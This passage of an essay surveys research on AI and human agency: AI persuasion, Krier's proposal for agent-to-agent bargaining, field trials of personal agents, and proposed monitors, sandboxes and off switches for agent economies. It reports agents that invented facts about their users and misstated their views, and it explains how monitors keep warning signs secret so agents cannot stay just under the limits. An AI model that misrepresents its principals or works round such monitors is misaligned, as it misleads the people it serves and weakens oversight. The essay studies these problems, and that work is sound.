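People can change their minds without losing autonomy. Someone who learns a relevant fact and revises her opinion has used her judgment well, and AI can help with this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and colleagues (2026) showing that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. Koralus was encouraged by the finding that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but Thomas Costello, who led that study, has since found with other colleagues that AI can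 also talk people into them. The important questions are whether the new belief is true and whether the person could have recognised a false one.

Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. AI raised over three times as much as professional canvassers did, but a few months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether frequent conversations would make the effects last, though people outside a paid study can end a conversation whenever they want.

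AI could make people's views more alike if it argued the same way with everyone. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Debaters picked the positions that the AI argued for in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that in ordinary use, AI developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will defend, even if everyone had equal access to the models. This is a problem for Hoffman's plan to protect agency through broad access. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap persuasion could have a decentralising effect by helping small charities and campaigners compete with richer rivals.

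HumanAgencyBench offers tentative evidence of a subtler pressure towards conformity. In one test, users say they care about something odd, such as palindromes, and ask for help choosing between that and money or another ordinary benefit. On average, the models scored only 42% for respecting the user's preference. Anthropic's models, which did best across the whole benchmark, did worst on this test, at 25%. Few people have preferences like these, so it would be useful to repeat the test with real minority tastes and religious commitments.

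### Do people say afterwards that they chose well?

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back upset. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Such regret appeared in about one in 5,500 conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people may not return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

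User satisfaction is an even less reliable guide. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were lower when people had acted on a script the AI wrote and regretted it, but they were still above average when people had come to believe something false, such as that the police were conspiring against them.

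Potentially harmful conversations became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because Claude changed, users came to trust it with more personal problems, or different people began leaving ratings.

### What makes the difference?

The same GPT-4 model left one group of students worse off and did another group little or no harm, so the results depend on the assistant's design as well as the underlying technology. Students with the ordinary chatbot could have asked it for explanations, but many used it as a "crutch". An assistant that protects learning by default may therefore help more than advice to use AI thoughtfully. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had a reason to delegate to AI because they were told to finish as fast as possible, which many employers also want.

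The studies suggest that AI does the least damage when people still have to do the part of a task that teaches them something. For a developer, this can mean fixing an error alone or working out why the AI's code runs. An assistant that questions its users, as Koralus proposes, might have a similar effect, but none of these experiments compared such an assistant with one that simply answers.

Slowing AI down might also help people to think, since it removed the AI's advantage over the debaters. But participants said they learned less from the slower AI and found its arguments weaker. If the AI's information is accurate, limiting how much it can say leaves people less informed.

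Developers could build more supportive assistants, but they may have little incentive to. They often train assistants with a preference model, an AI system that predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged answers that took over the user's judgment. Good behaviour can also disappear between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on HumanAgencyBench for declining to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Some users would welcome the change, and assistants sold as companions are designed to do what this test penalises.

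### How could researchers measure autonomy?

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after a task of at most 35 minutes, so their study doesn't show whether the developers had caught up or fallen further behind a week later. The learning experiments also used models that had been surpassed by 2026, when AI agents could work for long stretches unprompted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because users don't have to think about what to ask. But people might learn more from newer models if those models teach better.

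Real usage data have the opposite weakness, because they cover millions of conversations but don't show what people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) proposes a study to connect the two kinds of evidence, and describes a pilot that shows how easily researchers could draw the wrong conclusion. Students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but differences in format, timing and stakes could also explain the gap.

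A good measure of AI's effect on agency would have to test people's judgment as well as their skill, over months. To study decisions about money, for example, researchers could take a thousand people with little financial experience, ask what each wants from life, and randomly give them an assistant that makes recommendations, an assistant that asks questions, or a human adviser. The adviser group is needed for comparison because people who rely on an accountant also get less practice. After a year, the researchers would withdraw the help and offer everyone an unfamiliar pension plan. They could then see who chooses a plan that fits their aims, who spots a mistake planted in the brochure, and who can say what would change their mind. Comparing the choices would also show whether one assistant had made its users more alike.

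The researchers should run some of these tests with the assistant still available. Autonomy includes delegating well, so a person who notices bad advice and overrules it has kept an important part of it, even if she couldn't have done the calculations herself.

Keeping the groups separate for a year would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a clear warning. The researchers solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and recording screens, but few people would tolerate a year of screen recording in their private lives.

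People's aims may also change during the study. If a woman begins the year wanting to retire early and ends it wanting to start a business, the assistant may have helped her discover what she cares about, or it may have talked her into the new plan. If the researchers compared her choice with her original aims, they would count both cases as a loss of agency. They could instead ask someone with no connection to the assistant to raise the best objections to her new plan, then see whether she still wants it a few months later.

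## How could AI agents coordinate people without a central planner?

People who judge well for themselves can still fail to get what they all want. Thirty households, for example, might gladly pay a noisy builder to start later but never make him an offer. Towns usually settle such conflicts with a general rule, such as a ban on building work before eight. Séb Krier thinks AI agents could negotiate deals between the people involved instead. He builds on Ronald Coase's theory of bargaining and Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources.

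### Why the cost of bargaining matters

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that restraining a business to protect its neighbours also causes harm. In Coase's example, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, but stopping the machines would harm the confectioner. Economists used to ask how to restrain the business, whereas Coase argued that the real problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

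In another of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him $3. He keeps the same number of cattle either way, and the law affects only who pays whom.

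This result, now known as the Coase theorem, holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. If the transaction costs exceed the gains from a deal, nobody makes the deal, and the law's original allocation of rights stays in place even when a different one would be better for everyone. Coase considered direct government regulation as an alternative for smoke that drifts over a whole town, but he noted that a government lacks the competitors that keep an ordinary firm in check.

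Ostrom, a political scientist, studied shared resources that each user can profit from overusing. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes experiments in which participants could talk but could not enforce their promises. Those who talked took less and earned more in total, although game theorists would expect talking to change nothing. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenge the belief that governments always look after such resources better than their users do. This is good evidence that people can coordinate without a planner, but weaker support for Krier, because Ostrom's participants talked to each other, while Krier would leave most of the talking to software and rely heavily on prices.

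### From a preference to a deal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that people have put up with blunt rules mainly because bargaining was too expensive. Like Hayek, he doubts that planners can know what people on the spot know. He would give each person an AI agent, which would begin by learning that person's preferences from conversations, adjustable settings and experience. It might learn that someone tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the journey.

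The agent then turns these preferences into prices and broadcasts them. In Krier's main example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma posts a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. A delivery truck's agent, planning a route, adds up the "clean air fee" for all the households and compares it with the cost of another route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detour would cost $3. If forty households ask for five cents each, the total is $2, so the truck's agent pays and the truck drives through. If they ask for ten cents each, the total is $4, so the truck takes the detour. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay other drivers to clear the way.

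When people set prices separately, the total can be too high. Each household could ask for a few cents more without losing much traffic, but if all forty did so, the trucks would stop coming and nobody would earn anything. Neighbours can avoid this by agreeing on one price as a coalition. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to ask a factory for a price for its extra pollution, as a trade union asks for a wage.

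The agents also have to enforce the deal. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until software confirms that both sides have done what they promised. An agent that cheats would lose its reputation and find it harder to make deals. If the truck's owner still refused to pay, the residents could go to court.

Krier would use prices for matters such as delivery routes, but he doesn't want money to settle everything, so he would give each person an equal vote on community values such as a neighbourhood's character. This leaves open who decides which method applies when a matter could fit either, as with his example of a new building.

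### Whom does the agent serve?

Krier compares an agent's loyalties to a set of Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, so an agent must not help its user commit fraud or hire a hitman. The company that provides the agent sets the next layer of rules and may refuse topics it considers harmful. Within both limits, the agent is the user's "tireless, personal advocate", and she can tune it to her own values.

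This arrangement relies on competition to keep providers honest. Krier expects the cost of switching agents to approach zero, so that users quickly abandon one that exploits them. But an agent is useful because it has spent years learning about its user, and a new one would have to start again unless the user could transfer that knowledge. Krier wants users to control their profiles, which would help. Users would also have to notice the exploitation, and people are bad at noticing when AI misleads them.

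In one of his examples, a health insurer offers a woman lower premiums if she lets her own agent discourage her from buying sugary food. She agrees freely, and the saving may be worth it. But the agent that is meant to represent her now also nudges her on the insurer's behalf, which is close to the influence Koralus warns about.

The state keeps an essential role as "framework guarantor". It defines property rights, enforces contracts, punishes crime and protects constitutional rights, while agents settle the details. It also bans some actions outright because, as Krier concedes, nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen.

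### Ten owners and a developer

Krier also applies the scheme to housing. A developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every nearby homeowner to agree to a price. Any of them could hold out for an absurd sum, so Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least she would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier thinks owners do best by being honest, because an owner who overstates her minimum won't raise her own payment but might lead the developer to refuse the offer.

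He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose the developer would gain $70,000 from the building and ten owners would each lose between $0 and $10,000, with every amount in that range equally likely and each owner's loss independent of the others'. The owners' losses would total less than $70,000 about 99% of the time, so the building would nearly always be worth more than it costs. But the developer can afford to pay the ten owners only $7,000 each. If all of them must accept the same price, any owner who would lose more than $7,000 can stop the deal. The chance that none of them would lose more than that is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

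Adding more owners makes this worse, even if the developer's gain grows in proportion.

| Owners | Developer's gain | Gain exceeds total losses | One price satisfies everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | $14,000 | 82% | 49% |
| 5 | $35,000 | 94% | 17% |
| 10 | $70,000 | 99% | 2.8% |
| 20 | $140,000 | 99.9% | 0.08% |

An owner can also gain by exaggerating her loss. The common price has to match the highest claim, or the owner who made it would refuse. Suppose the highest true loss is $5,000. If everyone is honest, the price is $5,000, and the owner with that loss gains nothing. If she claims $6,500 instead, the developer pays $65,000 in total, which is still below its $70,000 limit, and she makes a profit of $1,500. She may not know that hers is the highest claim, but if it isn't, the exaggeration makes no difference. However, she doesn't know the developer's limit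 either, and if she claims too much, she prevents a deal that would have suited everyone.

This problem goes beyond Krier's rule. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that it can arise with just one buyer and one seller. If each privately knows what something is worth to them, and either might value it more, no voluntary rule can guarantee every worthwhile sale without a subsidy. For example, a neighbour who would accept $30 for a noisy evening has a reason to ask for $60, and a host who would pay $50 has a reason to offer $20. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, even the best rule produces a deal only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's.

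*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when a yes-or-no decision on a project needs everyone's agreement, and people's valuations are private and independent, the chance that a worthwhile project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows. The paper also gives an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

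The example of the ten owners shows why. Suppose a rule approves the building whenever the claimed losses total less than $70,000. To keep an owner honest, the rule has to pay her as much as she could have got by exaggerating. If the other nine would lose $45,000 between them, she could claim the full $10,000 and the building would still go ahead, so she must receive $10,000 even if her true loss is $1,000. Her neighbours are usually in the same position, and ten payments of $10,000 come to $100,000, far more than the developer gains.

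Cheap computing doesn't solve this, because owners have a reason to hide the information the group needs. An owner's agent may know exactly what she would accept, but Krier wants the agent to be her loyal advocate and her profile to be completely private. An agent that revealed her true minimum would be a poor negotiator, and if it kept the figure secret, the group still wouldn't know it.

There are ways around the theorems. If a building's noise would affect all the neighbours similarly, one owner's claim is evidence of the others' losses, which a well-designed rule can use. The owners could also stop requiring unanimity. At $7,000 each, at least six of the ten would accept about 85% of the time. But as many as four might then lose more than they received, as can happen to the losing side in any vote.

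### Would a tax make people honest?

Krier's first remedy is a tax on declared value, which economists call a Harberger tax. An owner who claims her property is worth $10 million in order to block a development would have to keep paying a percentage of that amount. In the usual version, anyone may also buy the property at the declared price, so an owner who declares too low a value risks losing it.

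The tax discourages exaggeration, but no single rate makes everyone honest. Suppose there is one owner and one developer, and the most the developer would pay is equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000. The owner would lose *c* dollars if the deal closed, claims she would lose *p*, and pays a tax of *t* times her claim whether or not it closes. Her expected profit is (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*/10,000) − *tp*, which is highest when *p* = ½[*c* + 10,000(1 − *t*)].

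| True loss | Best claim with no tax | Best claim with a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| $5,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| $8,000 | $9,000 | $6,500 |

Honesty pays only if the tax rate equals the chance that the developer would meet the owner's true price. That chance is 80% for an owner who would lose $2,000, but 20% for one who would lose $8,000. (A yearly tax could be much lower, because offers are rare in any one year, but someone would still have to estimate how rare.)

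The owner's $8,000 loss is real, perhaps because she has lived on her street for fifty years. Under the 50% tax, her best option is to claim $6,500 and pay $3,250 in tax. If the developer accepts, she also receives $1,500 less than she loses. The tax gets more deals done by giving up the voluntary consent that made bargaining attractive.

Krier puts more weight on a second remedy for owners who block worthwhile buildings. Anyone who vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who would have benefited, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents, and agents would work out the amount. But the tenants have as much reason to exaggerate their gains as the owners have to exaggerate their losses. Owners would also have to pay to refuse a building, whereas before, the developer had to pay them to accept it.

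Krier can reasonably reply that his scheme only has to do better than a planning board, which also blocks good projects and approves bad ones. It is most likely to work in small disputes, such as one over a party that disturbs a single neighbour. Even a delivery truck could run into trouble, because one household that asks for $500 would close the street to trucks.

### Who starts with which right?

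Someone has to own the right to peace and quiet before anyone can sell it. In Coase's example, a rancher keeps the same number of cattle whether or not he is liable for the crops they damage, but he is richer if the farmer has to pay him. Krier accepts that the starting rights also affect the outcome, because poor people can't bid as much and because people demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He calls the starting rights a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic governments change them.

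In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier explains how a town could keep its 11 p.m. noise curfew but make it negotiable. Anyone who wanted quiet before eleven would have to pay the party's host, and the host would have to pay for permission to be noisy after eleven.

Other disputes have no existing rule to start from. Benzell asks about a man in a neighbouring office who never showers. Krier leans towards letting the man be, since the smell doesn't injure anyone. Fradkin objects that it certainly harms him. Bargaining can't settle this disagreement, because the man and his neighbour first have to decide which of them should pay.

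A right to cause harm can also encourage threats. Coase saw that a rancher might enlarge his herd just so the farmer would pay him to shrink it again, but he thought this was only a preliminary to a deal and wouldn't affect the final result. AI agents could make such threats with very little effort or expense. Someone's agent could announce a loud party every evening and collect money from the neighbours for cancelling it. A town would need rules to tell real plans from bluffs, and those rules would bring back some of the effort and expense that agents were supposed to remove.

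### Unequal money and unequal agents

Suppose a rich family asks $50 to let a diesel truck past their house, and a poor family asks $2 because they need the money. The truck will use the poor family's street, even if their child has worse asthma. Every driver and household would have agreed to the deal, but the pollution would still end up where people are poorest.

Krier thinks coalitions would help, because a factory can't ignore 10,000 poor residents who bargain together, even if it can ignore one. Together they could demand a larger share of the factory's profit, but if they all need money urgently, they may still settle for less than a rich suburb would. He also suggests that governments or charities provide basic agents, as courts provide public defenders, or give everyone credits to spend on computing. A free agent would give the poor family a better negotiator, but they would still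 need the $2 just as much unless someone also gave them money.

Rich people might also have better agents. Krier answers that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns. The comparison is weak because phones don't negotiate against each other, as agents would. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin about a trial at Anthropic in which, as he recalled it, people with stronger models got better deals and the others didn't realise they had done worse. He still thinks people would be better off with a weaker agent than with none.

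### Frictions worth keeping

Some transaction costs are useful. When writing a job application took an evening, employers could tell that the applicant was interested. AI can now write hundreds of tailored applications in that time, so an application is much weaker evidence of interest. Similarly, a councillor who receives a thousand complaints from agents can't tell which residents care about the issue.

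In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect similar trouble between agents. If it costs almost nothing to act, agents can wear each other down with endless offers, flood services with requests and perhaps set off sudden crashes. They therefore consider a tiny tax on every interaction, but warn that it has drawbacks. Krier co-authored the paper, so he accepts that a society may have to restore some of the friction he argues for removing in his essay.

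Payment can also spoil relationships that work without it. A neighbour who turns down his music as a favour may stop doing so for free once he can charge for it. Krier agrees that reciprocity and civic participation are worth protecting, and he doesn't want all of life to become transactions. Benzell raised an extreme case from the video game *Helldivers 2*, where citizens fill in a questionnaire and an algorithm calculates the best policy. Krier called this very undesirable. He would like agents to handle matters people would otherwise neglect, such as a council meeting he would never have attended.

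That is a sensible limit, but people would have to maintain it themselves. Tocqueville's Americans learned to govern by running schools and fire brigades together, and people who only read a monthly summary of what their agents had agreed wouldn't get that practice. Krier expects people to start with small things, such as calendars and office thermostats, and to extend the system as they come to trust it. If each step is convenient, they may also hand over disputes that would have taught them how to live together.

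### Rulers who can't bind themselves

A deal needs someone to enforce it, and nobody can enforce a deal against the enforcer. Acemoglu calls this the problem of the "political Coase theorem". Suppose residents pay a government not to build a runway near their homes. The next government can keep the money and build it anyway. A ruler might promise to give up some power in exchange for money, but the people paying him know he could use his remaining power to take the money back.

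Krier admits that this is tricky, but argues that public records of prices and payments would make theft and bribery easier to spot, and that software could audit government spending for signs of corruption. This should help in a country where courts and voters can already punish officials. It would do less to restrain a ruler who controls the courts, because he could switch off the auditing software or have someone rewrite it. He might also misuse the agents' records, which would show what each citizen cares about and how much money it would take to change her mind.

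### When many agents add up to AGI

Krier expects a large population of cheaper, specialised agents that trade with each other, rather than one giant AI that does everything, because a giant AI would be too expensive to run for simple jobs. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI could first arrive this way. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, many agents with limited abilities combine their skills until the group can do things that no single agent could.

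They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes charge of the job and sends a second to search for company filings and market news. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts together the report, which it couldn't have produced alone. If enough such groups form across enough subjects, the network might count as generally intelligent. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better system for dividing up tasks.

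Most safety methods apply to a single model, which its developer can test before release. No single developer would release a patchwork AGI, so there might be no obvious moment to test it, and people might not notice that it had arrived. It could also include people, whom agents might hire for narrow jobs or physical work while setting the goals themselves. Techno-humanists instead want people to set the goals and agents to do the jobs.

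The falling transaction costs that would let neighbours bargain over noise in Krier's essay could also bring about an AGI that nobody planned. Tomašev and colleagues note that if agents remain expensive to connect, the network will stay sparse, which delays the danger. If common standards make connecting them almost free, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, starting with the design of the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether people planned them and by how easily activity crosses into the human economy. Without intervention, an agent economy would probably be unplanned, and activity would cross easily. The researchers would instead put agents in a "sandbox", a closed-off environment with monitored gates. Each agent would have an identity that links it to a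 legal owner. Before an important job, the agent would leave a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity surged.

The other layers cover the agents themselves, supervision and the law. Every agent would have to pass safety tests and have a reliable off switch. Monitors would look for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable, and would keep some of the warning signs secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below the limits. Governments would assign liability, require insurance and prevent any one group of agents from gathering too much computing power.

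Several layers of safeguards are safer than one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Tomašev and colleagues point out that many agents may be copies of one model, which would make it easier for them to work together. But if the overseers and monitors were also copies, one flaw could affect both the trading agents and the systems watching them. Agents could also act too often for people to review everything they do. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proposed safeguards are still undeveloped.

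The plan also needs someone to run the register of identities, set the secret warning signs and freeze the assets of agents that break the rules. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this requires some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the patchwork AGI could capture it. Whoever ran this system could shut a person out of the market by suspending her agent, and so would have great power over people even without planning their lives.

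## What happened when coordination through AI agents was tried?

For Krier's scheme to work, an AI agent has to learn what its principal wants, find people who want something compatible, agree on terms with their agents and get everyone to keep the agreement. Researchers have started to test whether agents can do these things. The most ambitious test took place in a temporary village whose residents hoped it would succeed.

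### An agent for every resident

Edge Esmeralda is a month-long gathering in Healdsburg, California, where people who work on technology, science and governance live together. In June 2026 its organiser, Edge City, ran the Agent Village Experiment there with the Cosmos Institute. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* cites Krier's essay as one of the inspirations. Anyone who stayed for more than a day could have a personal agent, which they talked to through the messaging app Telegram. The agent could search the village calendar, recommend events and book a place. It could also negotiate with other residents' agents about whether their users should meet. Edge Esmeralda's *Agent Village Experiment* (2026), a set of slides for new users, compares an agent to a brilliant intern with "zero street smarts" and warns residents not to give it passwords or health details.

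The organisers published their predictions in advance (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). They expected people with active agents to make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones, and agents to quickly develop local customs. They thought residents would let agents handle logistics sooner than relationships, and that more people would take part in community decisions, though not necessarily in more depth. They also expected agents to bargain over time slots and venues, and some to use tactics that the people they represented wouldn't approve of.

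Kosters, Law and Vendrov (2026) led the experiment and reported the results in Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. The village's 239 agents received 4,866 recorded messages, about 20 each. At first, residents mostly asked practical questions, such as where dinner was or how to check in a bike. One resident was "completely addicted" to asking the bot instead of reading the documents.

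Residents also gave their agents 505 requests, from finding a co-founder to finding a new home for an 85-pound dog. Software from the company Index Network found 9,688 possible introductions, which the agents discussed with each other. An agent could ask a question, demand evidence or turn the idea down, and 82% of these discussions ended within two exchanges. Residents saw 572 suggestions and accepted 147, or about one in four, where accepting means that the people involved started chatting. Nodes Digest's *Agents Run a Village Experiment* puts the success rate at about one in 66 because it counts all the possible introductions, most of which residents never saw.

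The agents settled a typical accepted introduction in 4.9 seconds, while the people took 20 hours from the first match until both had said yes. Such easy matching also left residents with more promising conversations than they had time for, and after one talk four or five people messaged Vendrov to ask for a meeting. This is a mild version of the flood of requests that Tomašev and colleagues expect when agents can act with almost no effort.

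Residents had good reason to distrust agents' claims about them. One early user praised the setup, then found that the agent had invented a summary of the user's life. Other agents credited their principals with ideas they had never had. The agents also used up the village's shared supply of computing credits, although each was only working for its own principal. Ostrom's irrigators and forest users faced the same problem, but they could talk and agree on limits.

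### Who decided where the money went?

Residents also created 82 "Sims", AI personas with their own values and speaking styles, to help distribute a $10,000 community fund. (Nodes Digest mistakenly describes these as 82 simulations.) In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much good each project would do with different amounts of money. A program then combined the estimates to allocate that round's $1,000. The projects included filament for 3D printers, a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from old fishing nets.

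It is unclear whether the projects received the money. Edge City's *What Can My Agent Do?*, a guide for residents, promised "real money", and the organisers write that agents funded the proposals. Nodes Digest states that none of the figures represent money paid out. The organisers' report mentions a public ledger of the ten decisions but includes no record of payments.

No resident approved the final allocation before it went into the ledger. One owner thought their Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another had to correct a vote. The organisers recognise that people represented by Sims may read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments, which is the loss of practice that worried Tocqueville. They also want future versions to have recusal rules. Without such rules, a Sim could exaggerate the value of its owner's project and draw money away from other projects.

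### What can a village of enthusiasts show?

The residents had chosen to spend days or weeks at an event about new technology, and many could write software. In *edge city recap*, fazexpoint (2026) reports paying $800 for a single week. The people who ran the experiment also believed in the idea, and Index Network supplied the figures on its own product. So we can't infer from the village how many people in an ordinary town would want an agent, or how well one would work for them.

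It is also unclear how much the agents added, because the organisers' report doesn't include the comparison they had planned between residents with active and dormant agents. People in such a place also meet without agents. When fazexpoint arrived, someone at the front desk asked about the writer's interests and suggested people to talk to, and the writer's most important friendship of the month began when a campground coordinator offered a lift. The report also doesn't show how many of the 147 chats led to anything.

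The failures are more informative than the successes because these residents were unusually patient and had engineers nearby. If agents here invented facts about the people they represented, they would probably do the same in a town where fewer people knew how to correct them.

The experiment provided the least evidence about bargaining, although the announcement had "Coasean bargaining" in its title. The organisers don't describe any trades of time slots or venues, or report any collusion between agents. One resident's agent spread the word about a trip to the coast until somebody organised it, but nobody had to be paid to go.

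### Selling ping-pong balls at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether AI agents could agree on prices. Over one week, 69 employees in San Francisco each had $100 and a Claude agent to trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then haggled in the office's messaging system, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man the same snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

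Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once with the same people and goods, but only the deals in one version counted. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. This let the researchers compare what the same object sold for with different agents.

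People represented by more capable agents got better deals. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was roughly an eighth of the price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, the same person paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models negotiate better.

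The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But these people had seen the results of all four markets side by side, whereas outside an experiment the owner of the bike would see only the $38. Krier expects users to abandon an agent that serves them badly, but to do that they would have to know it was serving them badly.

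Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to how often the person it represented sold something or how much they paid when buying. This counts against the idea that people can protect themselves by changing their agents' instructions, although Anthropic cites work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people's instructions did affect the results.

### A market with three hundred businesses

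Colleagues who will meet again have reasons to treat each other fairly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulated a less friendly market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers, menus and prices were artificial. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and her agent had to find out which restaurants offered this and at what price.

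The researchers valued a correct order at twice its usual price. For example, if a meal usually costs $10, a customer who pays $9 for exactly what she wanted gains $11. If she wanted live music and the restaurant has none, the meal is worth nothing to her and she loses $9.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible total when the software gave them the three best matches for their customer. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading companies' models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu. This supports Krier's claim that agents can discover, with little effort, things that people wouldn't bother to ask about.

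When the researchers gave customers more choice by increasing the number of search results from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Results depended heavily on the model, but the newest wasn't always the best, at least with GPT-5 set to do very little reasoning. Some models were hard for dishonest businesses to fool, while others sometimes sent all their customers' money to such businesses.

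Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. A restaurant would then gain more by answering quickly than by cooking better food or charging less. Hayek's manufacturer saves tin because he pays attention to its price, and prices can't guide a market if buyers don't compare them. Newer models may no longer favor the first offer, but someone would have to check before trusting them with a market.

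### Writing a statement that a group can accept

Krier wants people to settle some matters by equal votes instead of prices, and AI can help by finding a position that many people could support. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People first write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group then criticises the winning draft, and the machine revises it.

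*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the study had 5,734 participants in Britain. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, a modest advantage, since 50% would be a tie. Groups were also less divided afterwards. Looking back on the results in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), several of the study's researchers put more weight on the machine's speed and scale than on its superiority to people.

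The machine's first drafts gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revised drafts gave them more. This may help when a small group would otherwise go unheard. It also suggests that people could gain influence by exaggerating their objections, which they would have more reason to do if the statement were used to make a decision.

Later work has raised other doubts. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The philosopher Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for agreement may have the wrong goal.

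Everyone in the 2024 study used the same mediator, so nobody could gain by bringing a better one, and they all had to write their own opinions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) let agents write the opinions instead. On its public website, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins debates while the user is away, writing an opinion for the user and ranking the statements that agents have proposed. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 debates.

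Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users brought from elsewhere wrote equally uniform opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative. But if agents fill the gaps in their notes with what their models tend to write anyway, the group loses the local knowledge that was supposed to justify having many agents.

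Users could correct anything their agent wrote, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The winning statements also tended to be vague, because naming who should act and by when loses support. AI models judged both how vague the statements were and how much support they had, so people might have rated them differently.

### Deals that people can't walk away from

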